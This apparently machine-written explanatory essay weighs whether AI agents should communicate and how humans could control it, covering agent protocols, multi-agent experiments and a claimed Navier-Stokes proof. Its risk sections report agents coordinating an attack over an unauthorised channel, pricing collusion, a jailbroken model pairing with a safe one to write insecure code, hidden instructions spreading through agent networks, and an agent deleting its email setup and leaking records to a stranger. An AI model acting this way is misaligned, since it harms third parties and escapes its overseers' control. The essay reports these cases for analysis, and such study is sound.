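# Should AI systems be allowed to communicate with one another, and must humans control it?

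## What counts as communication between AI systems, and what it means for humans to control it

AI systems communicate when one running system passes information to another that the second can act on. This includes messages, shared files and any other trace that one system leaves and another picks up. Computer scientists have designed languages for this purpose since the early 1990s. The question of who should control this communication has become more practical as AI agents have spread. Companies now run agents in groups and connect them to other companies' agents. Some people would let agents deal with one another under general rules, much as firms and citizens do. Others think a person should start each exchange, or at least be able to end it.

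An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that such a model has no lasting memory and cannot act on the world outside the conversation. Developers therefore wrap it in software that runs a loop. The agent takes in an observation, such as a user's request or an error message, retrieves relevant information from its memory, reasons, plans and chooses an action. It carries out the action through a tool such as a web browser, saves the outcome to memory, and starts again. Another agent can affect this loop by supplying an observation or changing the memory.

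An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant as an agent that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. When agents of two principals exchange information, at least two parties have a claim to control the exchange, and they may want different things from it.

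### Four ways to exchange information

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact. In the most centralised arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task and assigns the parts to the others. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes a main agent that starts "subagents", each of which does its part of the work and returns a result to the main agent. Sending all messages through one agent makes them easy to monitor, but Qi and colleagues note that it can also slow a large group down and that it makes the whole group dependent on that agent. Claude Code is not fully centralised, because subagents that the main agent has named can also message each other.

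Agents can also communicate without going through an orchestrator. In Claude Code's "agent teams", members write to each other directly and share a list of tasks. Qi and colleagues represent multi-agent systems as graphs, with agents as points and communication links as lines between them. Peer-to-peer exchange is harder to oversee because there are more links. Ten agents need nine if one of them is the orchestrator, but 45 if everyone can write to everyone.

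Agents can also cooperate through shared files, without sending each other messages. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents worked on the same code "without active human intervention". Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. It could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. According to InfoQ (2026), an agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a common folder, so that the others would leave that task alone.

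*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system whose agents have no direct contact. They read from and write to a public space called the "blackboard", and a control unit chooses which agent acts next based on the question, the messages so far and the agents' abilities. The agents have no separate memories because every message stays on the blackboard.

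Agents from different organisations usually don't share an orchestrator or a folder, so engineers used to write custom code to connect each pair. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to replace that code with a single set of rules. That June, it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts, on 17 August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

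Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, sets out how an exchange runs:

1. An agent publishes a "card" at a fixed address on its owner's website. The card states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to prove one's identity to it.
2. A second agent reads the card and sends a message that describes some work.
3. The receiving agent may answer at once. Otherwise it opens a task with its own number, and the task moves through a fixed set of states, from "submitted" and "working" to "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". It can also pause to wait for further input or for authorisation.
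4. Whatever the task produces, a document for instance, goes back to the agent that asked for it.

Throughout, each agent sees the card and the state of the task, but not the other agent's memory, model, tools or plan. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which people often mention in this context, connects an agent to tools and data rather than to other agents.

It is hard to say how widely A2A is used. The foundation says more than 150 organisations support it and gives working examples, including Huawei's phone assistant, which uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside other apps. This information comes from the project itself, and backing a standard takes less work than adopting it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), which compares nine protocols, finds that no universally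 accepted standard has emerged yet.

### Four questions in one

People who argue about "human control" of communication between AI agents may be asking any of four questions: whether agents may communicate at all, who starts the communication, who can limit or stop it, and whether people can understand it. A system can be under human control in one of these respects but not in others, so it helps to ask the questions separately.

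The compiler project shows that a person can permit and initiate communication without supervising it. Communication is human-initiated if it happens only because a person decided that these particular agents should communicate. Carlini's agents meet that test because he chose to set them to work on the same code, even though he did not supervise their exchanges. An A2A agent that finds a partner by reading its card may not meet the test. The agent's principal decided that a job should get done, and perhaps that the agent could seek help, but may never have heard of the partner. The foundation presents it as an advantage that agents delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff".

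Communication is human-controlled if a person can restrict who takes part, restrict what they exchange, or stop the exchange. The A2A protocol supports some of this, because a client can cancel an unfinished task and a task can wait for authorisation. But the client is often itself an agent, and the input a task waits for may not come from a human, so someone has to design the system to involve a person. Being able to start an exchange also doesn't mean being able to undo it. If an agent has already passed on a customer's address, closing the channel prevents further messages but does not retract the address.

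An exchange is legible to the degree that a person can read a message and understand what it will cause the receiver to do. Plain English doesn't guarantee this, since an outsider who reads "Use the same approach as last time" learns almost nothing. Qi and colleagues model a message as depending on the sender, the receiver and all the information available to the sender at that moment, and an overseer who sees only the message lacks most of this. Because A2A is opaque, the overseer can't see the receiver's memory or plan either. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected that the background machines share when they communicate would often not be immediately interpretable to humans, even if the machines developed no private language.

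*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a review of 18 protocols for communication between AI agents, finds increasingly mature support for delivering messages and fixing their format, but limited means for clarifying or verifying what they mean. Developers have to handle meaning in each application. Someone reading a log of every A2A message may therefore learn who said what to whom, but not how the receiver will interpret it.

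### Five positions, from strict to loose

Different answers to the four questions lead to five positions. These positions are points on a scale for comparing proposals, and the same person may well hold one position for a hospital and another for a coding project.

| Position | May agents communicate? | Who may start it? | Who can limit or stop it? | Must people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
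| Prohibition | No | Nobody | The question does not arise | The question does not arise |
| A human decision for every exchange | Yes, case by case | A person, each time | That person, by refusing | Well enough to decide |
| Authorised channels under monitoring | Yes, on approved channels | People or agents | Whoever runs the channel | A monitor must, and it may be an AI system |
| Any channel, provided the messages are legible | Yes | People or agents | Left open | Yes |
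| Free communication under rules and institutions | Yes | People or agents | Institutions, often after the fact | Only where a rule requires it |

Prohibiting communication between AI systems rules out an orchestrator with a single subagent as well as a swarm, in which dozens to thousands of agents work at the same time. Taken literally, it even stops a user from copying one chatbot's answer into another, since information passes between the two systems and the second acts on it.

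That user is the model case for those who want a human to decide on every exchange, because a person has looked at the text and chosen to send it on. This is hard to do when there are many exchanges. If each of the compiler project's sessions had claimed just one task, someone would have had to approve nearly 2,000 text files. Links between machines in a data centre can also carry far more information per second than human language, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, so requiring a person to approve every message would slow the systems to that person's pace.

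An authorised channel is a means of communication that the people responsible for the agents have provided or approved. A monitor is a person or an AI system that reads agents' messages, reasoning or actions to flag misconduct. Under this position, humans decide where messages may travel but do not approve each one. Some of the tools for this exist. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts agentgateway, a project that sits between agents and the infrastructure they run on and handles routing, policy and observation. A gateway can inspect only what passes through it, so this position depends on agents having no other way to reach each other.

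Under the legibility position, agents may open channels that are not on the approved list, as long as people can understand what goes over them. This is looser than the authorised-channel position in most respects, but not all. If two agents use an approved link to exchange compressed data that only an AI monitor can interpret, an advocate of authorised channels could accept this, but an advocate of legibility could not. The reverse is true if the agents leave plain English messages on a public website that nobody approved for the purpose.

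Under free communication, agents need no prior permission and can choose their partners, channels and language, but institutions still constrain their behavior. Dafoe and colleagues use "institutions" in the economists' broad sense, for the beliefs, norms and rules that shape what members of a group do. These include informal sanctions and reputation scores as well as contracts and courts. Supporters of free communication rely on institutions to deter misconduct, and accept that some will happen before anyone is penalized.

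### A note and a price

Suppose a coding agent writes itself a reminder, "clear the cache before running the tests", so that it can pick up the work the next day. Overnight, a different agent opens the same folder, reads the reminder and follows it. It is not obvious that the two have communicated. The agent languages of the 1990s treated a message as an act with a purpose. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) explains that, in this tradition, an agent that sends a "tell" message is trying to make the receiver believe something. The agent that wrote the reminder was not trying to make anyone else believe anything.

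Under this section's definition, however, the reminder is communication, because information passed from one system to another that could act on it. This seems the better test for control. The second agent clears the cache whether or not the first agent meant the reminder for it, and a rule based on purpose would require the overseer to work out what the first agent intended.

Prohibition forbids the arrangement that let a second agent read the note. This would be awkward to enforce, because agents need stored text to remember anything, and in the blackboard system they use the same store for memory and communication. Each agent would need a private store that no other agent can open. A rule that requires a human decision for every exchange also forbids the note, since the person who put both agents in the folder never decided on this exchange. Under authorised channels, the answer depends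 on whether someone approved the folder as a place for agents to share information and whether a monitor reads it. The legibility position allows the note because any programmer could follow it, but would forbid a terser one that made sense only to its author. Free communication also allows the note, unless a rule protects its contents. The answer would be less clear if the note held a user's private data. Gabriel and colleagues list privacy norms for exchanges between assistants among the open questions.

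Prices are harder to classify. Two competing online shops might each have an agent that sets prices. The agents exchange no messages, but each can see what the other charges. One raises its price and the other follows. After some weeks, both have learned that the other will answer a price cut with its own, and customers pay more than before. Dafoe and colleagues cite arguments from economics and law that AI pricing may raise the risk of collusion between firms even without explicit communication. Collusion here means cooperation against the interests or instructions of principals or of third parties, in this case the customers. Qi and colleagues class such influence as "implicit communication" and report an experiment by Buscemi and co-workers in which language-model agents aligned their numerical strategies over repeated rounds through their visible choices alone.

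A price counts as communication because it is a trace that another system can act on. This makes the definition uncomfortably broad, since almost anything one agent does in view of another also counts, even a self-driving car's braking. Restricting the term to deliberate signals would avoid this, but it would exclude the reminder in the folder and the pricing case, in which people lose money.

Prohibition therefore forbids the two agents to react to each other's prices, which in practice means hiding rivals' prices from them or keeping one of them out of the market. Requiring a human decision for every exchange forbids it unless a person approves each price change, and that person would probably not consider what the new price signals to the other shop. If agents may use only authorised channels, the public price list would probably be allowed, and control would then depend on the monitor.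 A monitor working for either shop has little reason to object, since both shops gain. The legibility position permits the exchange if humans need only be able to read the message, since anyone can read a price of $19.99. It forbids the exchange if they must also be able to tell from the price what the rival's agent will do next, which nobody can.

Under free communication with rules, the agents may post and read prices but may not coordinate them, much as societies already forbid firms to coordinate their pricing. Investigators would have to identify violations from the pattern of prices, because there are no messages to find.

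## The case for permitting it: cooperation multiplies what AI systems can do

The main argument for letting AI agents communicate is that they can do more together than apart. It runs as follows:

1. Many valuable tasks divide into parts.
2. Agents that share results outperform the same number of agents working apart.
3. The gain is large enough to justify the risk.
4. A general ban on communication would therefore forfeit a gain worth having.

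The benefit of sharing depends heavily on the task, and on some tasks a team of agents does worse than a single agent. Teams also usually use more computation than single agents, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the messages they exchange.

### Ten agents and three steps

Suppose a task has three steps that an agent must solve in order, and each agent has a 20% chance of solving each step. An agent working alone finishes the task with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If ten agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − (1 − 0.008)^10, or about 8%.

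If the ten agents instead share every step they solve, they all try the first step, and once any of them solves it, they all go on to the second. The probability that at least one of the ten solves a given step is 1 − 0.8^10, about 89%. The task has three steps, so the probability that they finish it is (1 − 0.8^10)^3, about 71%. It would take about 155 isolated agents to reach the same probability.

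The difference comes from partial successes. When an isolated agent solves the first step and fails at the second, no other agent can build on its solution, so sharing matters more on longer tasks. Sharing makes no difference on a one-step task, but with six steps, ten isolated agents succeed less than 0.1% of the time and ten that share succeed about 51% of the time.

The calculation treats the agents' attempts as independent, which is doubtful if they are copies of one model. Copies share the same training, so they tend to get stuck in the same places. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of being too hard for any copy to solve, and each copy solves any other step with probability 0.4. A single agent's chance at a step is still 0.2 on average, but ten copies that share solved steps now finish the task only about 12% of the time, against 6% for ten isolated copies. If the copies always succeeded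 and failed together, ten would be no better than one. Using different models, or telling agents to try different approaches, makes their failures less alike.

The calculation also assumes that the group can recognise a correct result. Suppose its check accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the group picks an accepted answer at random to build on. Its chance of success drops from 71% to about a third, and more than half the time it ends up with a wrong answer that passed every check. The isolated agents also need a reliable check, since someone has to pick the one good answer out of ten, but they can't spread each other's mistakes.

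A less obvious assumption is that each agent tries each step only once. A single agent that gets thirty tries and keeps every step it solves finishes the task about 96% of the time without sending a message. The group of ten also makes up to thirty attempts, but some are wasted because several agents may solve the same step in the same round. The group's advantage is speed, since it needs three rounds and the lone agent may need thirty.

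### Which tasks divide

Searching for information is easy to divide among several AI agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature of Claude, its AI assistant, in which a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, and passes only its findings back. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system found them by splitting the list among subagents, while a single agent searching step by step failed to find them.

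On Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 model leading smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Running subagents and tools in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Both figures come from Anthropic's own testing of its product, and the company does not report giving the single agent an equal amount of computation.

Even here, dividing the work took some effort. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents distracted each other with too many updates. When the lead agent's instructions were vague, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that teams were poorly suited to work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and it considered most coding a weaker case for using them.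 Carlini's 16 agents have since written a compiler together, so teams can work for some coding too, at least when the project is large enough to split.

Some tasks can hardly be divided among agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of test tasks. One set tested planning in the video game Minecraft, where agents had to craft objects from raw materials. To make a wall out of the stone diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe took one quick lookup and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on these tasks.

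Team size also matters. *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for a similar effect in teams of AI agents that build web applications. It counts tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. As a team grew, the number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight agents, then rose, while the team's total kept rising. Using more tokens costs more money, but a team of 20 may still be worth paying for if it finishes sooner or builds something better.

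### Communication or computation?

Communication may not explain Anthropic's results, since a single agent allowed to use as many tokens might have done just as well. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". A single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, while a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

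A single agent can't always use a larger token budget, though. Once its context window is full, extra tokens push out earlier findings. Several agents with separate windows can hold more between them, provided they pass on what matters. This advantage requires very little communication. In Anthropic's system, the subagents reported to the lead agent but could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked.

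To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to hold computation fixed and vary only the communication. Kim and colleagues came close. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, with the same tools and instructions. Single agents and teams had the same maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so a single agent got more rounds than each member of a team. One kind of team had an orchestrator, one had agents that debated directly, and one combined both. In the fourth kind, the agents worked in isolation and the system simply joined their outputs. The table compares the isolated teams with the best of the teams that exchanged messages, showing each as a percentage change from a single agent's average score.

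| Task | Single agent's score | Isolated team | Best team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% (orchestrator) |
| Finding information on the web | 0.318 | −35% | +9.2% (direct debate) |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −11% | +5.6% (direct debate) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −70% | −39.1% (orchestrator and direct exchange) |

In financial analysis, agents achieved about 70% of the gain without exchanging any messages, so the benefit of communication was real but smaller than the headline number. In web search, by contrast, isolated agents did much worse than a single agent, and a team did slightly better than a single agent only when its members exchanged messages. On the planning tasks, messages reduced the damage from splitting the work, but a single agent would still have been the better choice.

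Teams did less well on the other two sets of tasks. In software engineering, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 2% to 15%. On command-line tasks, isolated teams did 2% better than a single agent and orchestrated teams did 19% worse. These results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of communication a little. Nobody compared the isolated agents' answers or picked the best one, whereas an orchestrator could check its subagents' work. Some of the difference between the columns may come from this checking, which a person or a simple program could sometimes do even if the agents couldn't communicate. The budgets were also less equal than they sound. By Kim and colleagues' measure of overhead, isolated teams used 58% more than a single agent, debating teams 263% more and orchestrated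 teams 285% more.

Checking seems to matter. Kim and colleagues used the agents' records to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, and got a factor of 17.2 for isolated teams and 4.4 for orchestrated ones. The difference looks much smaller in final results, where teams' error rates were roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. Still, the finding fits the three-step example, in which sharing helps only if the group can tell good results from bad ones.

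One of their findings could weaken the case for teams as models improve. When a single agent already solved more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents tended to reduce performance. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models can do more of the same tasks alone. But people then give agents harder tasks, where a team may help again. The statistical model behind these patterns explains little more than a third of the variation in performance, so it gives only rough guidance about any particular task.

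### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Striking evidence for cooperation comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that the equations predict infinite speed after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for a solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had proved that a flow can break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official problem statement allows such a force, but most mathematicians study the case without one.

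OpenAI set groups of agents to work on several famous problems, and agents could send messages within their own group. About 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to collect the best ideas from each group, and passed these on to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas from other groups and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or one message for every 48,000 tokens.

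Outsiders cannot tell how much the messages contributed, because OpenAI does not report a run in which the same number of agents worked without them. The model was also new, "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", then the company's flagship, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version partway through. The model, computation, communication and human guidance all differed from earlier attempts.

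According to the account, agents within a group wrote to each other freely over a channel that OpenAI had provided and said it was monitoring. Staff decided to move ideas between groups. OpenAI's success is therefore evidence for permitting communication on a very large scale, but not for letting agents choose whom they communicate with.

Another 2026 result involved far fewer agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of a function related to the prime numbers, all lie on one line. Claude generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents, and proved that over 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42%. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number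 puzzle & fluid equations* has since reported a claimed proof of the full hypothesis, made with the help of AI and certified by specialists in computer-checked mathematics. Anthropic's experiment, like OpenAI's, did not include a comparison in which the agents worked without communicating.

#### Is the proof right?

OpenAI published a written proof together with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not match. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the Lean code needs five. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The computer check therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

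Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. On 11 September, the Clay Institute described the problem as apparently settled. But when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month, independent mathematicians had not yet finished reviewing the 166-page report or confirmed that the statement checked in Lean is the one OpenAI claims. A correct theorem would be enough for the argument about capability, but mathematicians who want to learn from the proof also need the written version to be right.

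#### Whose ideas were they?

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with him privately, had spent about a year on related problems with the help of Claude and Codex. Gusev and Bernal Neira explain that the pair extended an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for rough outside forces to smooth ones. Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force the day before OpenAI's announcement.

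Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted the same method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. Scientific American reports that, by Bubeck's account, OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

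OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected to the two. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that an OpenAI investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, which is a firmer claim. Outsiders can't check either statement.

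This matters for more than credit because, if the model had learned from the pair's drafts, some of what looks like the work of 10,000 cooperating agents would be a year's work by two people. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

### What a ban would forfeit

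These experiments measure gains in test scores, time and theorems, but not risk, so deciding whether the gains outweigh the harm that communicating agents might do requires a separate judgement. The people who gain may also not be the people who bear the risk, and an average over society would hide this difference. When OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 over a message board nobody had authorised, Hugging Face had no share in whatever the agents' cooperation was worth to OpenAI.

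The gain also costs money. Axios reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower, and a few million dollars is little to pay for solving a famous problem in mathematics. For everyday questions, though, Anthropic notes that the task has to be valuable enough to justify the cost of a team.

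The output's value is also hard to judge until someone has checked it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of coding agents a field of research, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to make useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. A fresh agent reviewed every result. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked themselves, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among respondents who work faster with AI, 46% use over a quarter of the time saved to check its output. If people can't keep up with checking the work of ten agents, running a thousand will mostly add to the unchecked work unless machines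 can check it reliably.

A ban would lose only the advantage that communicating agents have over the best alternative without communication. One alternative is to use isolated teams like Kim and colleagues'. A person could read their joined outputs without any agent seeing another's work, and in financial analysis this would keep most of the gain. Another is to give a single agent more time. These alternatives are weakest when a task is too large for one context window, when speed matters, or when agents need each other's partial results to make progress. For these tasks, the loss from a general ban would probably be large.

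But the capability argument rules out little besides a general ban. In all the successful cases, agents communicated over channels that their developers or users had set up, and in Anthropic's research system the subagents could report only to the lead agent. Someone who wants to restrict agents to authorised, monitored channels can therefore accept the whole argument. These studies didn't test whether agents can do more when they are free to choose their own partners and channels, so supporters of that freedom would need other evidence.

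Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that no single company or institution can control how fast this kind of research spreads, because anyone with access to current models can run a swarm. If they are right, a company that bans communication among its own agents gives up the benefits while others keep creating the risks. This is a good argument against acting alone. A rule that applied to everyone might still be worth having, but it would be hard to enforce when so many people can run swarms.

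### Agents that serve different people

So far, the agents have all worked for the same principal. Dafoe and colleagues argue that agents also need to communicate when they work for different people, even if this doesn't help them solve harder problems. As this becomes more common, their principals' interests will partly conflict and partly overlap. There will often be an arrangement that suits everyone better than what each agent would do on its own, but the agents have to find it. The paper argues that this takes four abilities: understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. It presents human cooperation as the precedent. On this view, agents that can't communicate will still get in each other's way and will find it harder to avoid conflict.

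Self-driving cars are the main example. A car that detects debris on the road could warn the cars behind it. A car that is blocking a narrow car park could signal that it is waiting for someone to pull out. Cars of different brands could drive close together in a convoy if they could signal their next moves to each other. A convoy could not wait for a person to approve each message, though people could decide in advance what the cars may communicate.

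Rules set by people can replace messages between such agents in situations that come up often and that someone has thought about in advance. Suppose two cars meet where the road narrows to one lane. If each decides at random whether to go or wait, both go a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time. A single message would settle which car goes first, but so would a traffic rule that gives priority to the car going uphill. Rules help less with the debris, because a car can't learn from a rule where the debris is.

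Messages also don't help much if the agents have reason to lie. Both passengers may be in a hurry, and either car could falsely claim to be carrying someone to hospital, so Dafoe and colleagues don't rely on communication alone. In one of their examples, a driver would let another car into the lane if that car could commit to moving on rather than staying there, but a promise to move on is useless unless the driver has reason to believe it.

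Agents that care only about their own principals can still have reason to keep promises. *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2020) discusses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. If the same two play many times, each can punish a betrayal in later rounds, so even selfish players can do better by cooperating. This makes it more plausible that strangers' agents can deal with each other peacefully. It also explains how the two online shops' pricing agents could keep prices high without sending a message, at their customers' expense.

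Dafoe and colleagues accept that the skills they want to build can do harm. Agents that cooperate well with each other can shut others out, and some abilities that help them cooperate also help them coerce. Bertino and colleagues worry that people will gradually hand more decisions to AI systems and stop paying attention to them, until it is unclear which decisions are left for people to make.

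## The case that humans must start and control it

People who want human control over communication between AI agents can accept that agents achieve more together. They worry that supervision does not keep up, because the same few people are supposed to watch a more capable group. A group may behave badly even if every member passed its tests. Agents pass errors, instructions and goals to one another, and when harm follows, it is hard to say who should be held responsible. So people should decide when agents communicate, and should be able to stop them.

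Every step of this argument is open to good objections. The conclusion also combines two requirements, that humans start exchanges between AI systems and that humans control them. A reason that humans should be able to stop an exchange may not be a reason that they should have to start it.

### Safe agents, unsafe groups

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of failure that such tests can miss: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

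Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

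In a conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for anyone. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which Piatti and co-workers had groups of language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Each agent gains by taking more, but if they all do, the resource collapses. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

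Collusion like that between the two online shops' pricing agents seems to happen in real markets too. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. In markets with two competitors, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

Only some of this counts against communication. One message about which way to pull over would have cleared the road for the ambulance, and the fishing agents might have done better if they had agreed on quotas. The petrol stations' algorithms needed no messages, so banning messages would not have helped their customers. The three kinds of failure are good evidence that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but they don't show that exchanging messages makes groups dangerous.

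An experiment by Jones and co-workers comes closer to showing that. They paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refuses harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards they had bypassed. When they asked for computer code with security holes, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. The pair succeeded 43% of the time because Claude 3 Opus solved the difficult parts that looked innocent and Llama 2 70B did the rest, so a model that refused harmful requests still contributed to the harm.

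Testing groups as well is practical for a company that runs a fixed team of its own agents, but much less practical for agents that interact with unfamiliar ones. Twenty kinds of agent can form 190 pairs, 1,140 trios and more than a million groups in total. Developers would also have to test their products together, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder this.

Groups of agents may develop dangerous aims that none of the members had. Someone might also doubt this. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk, and they called their own discussion of the subject speculative. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has made the subject less speculative.

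### What passes from agent to agent

To see how errors build up, Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles repeatedly, in a new style each time. After each rewrite, they checked how well the model could answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% at each step. Someone who tested only one rewrite might have found that loss acceptable.

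GPT-3.5 is an old model, and retelling the news humorously or for teenagers is likely to lose some detail. The later rewriters also had no access to the original. A group whose members can all check the source should do better, so this experiment is stronger evidence about long chains than about communication in general.

Instructions can spread much faster than errors accumulate. Gu and co-workers showed that one doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, because each affected agent passed on the hidden instructions in its routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If each affected agent passes the image to one new agent per round, the number affected doubles every round and reaches a million after 20. A supervisor who checks the network after ten rounds finds about a thousand affected agents, or 0.1% of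 the network, and has only ten more rounds to act.

Goals can also change as agents pass them along. When an orchestrator gives part of a task to an agent, and that agent gives part of it to another, each describes the job in its own words. The last agent may therefore follow its instructions exactly and still not do what the principal wanted.

But the channels that spread mistakes also carry corrections. Agents that can warn each other might catch more errors than they spread, depending on how they behave in practice.

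### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six AI agents in a live setting. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus. Each worked around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from anyone's personal files. The agents could use email, run commands and rewrite their own instructions, and they exchanged messages with their owners and each other on Discord, a chat service.

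Several of the worst failures involved only one agent and one person. An agent called Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret. It also gave 124 email records to someone who was not its owner. A rule about communication between agents would not have prevented either failure.

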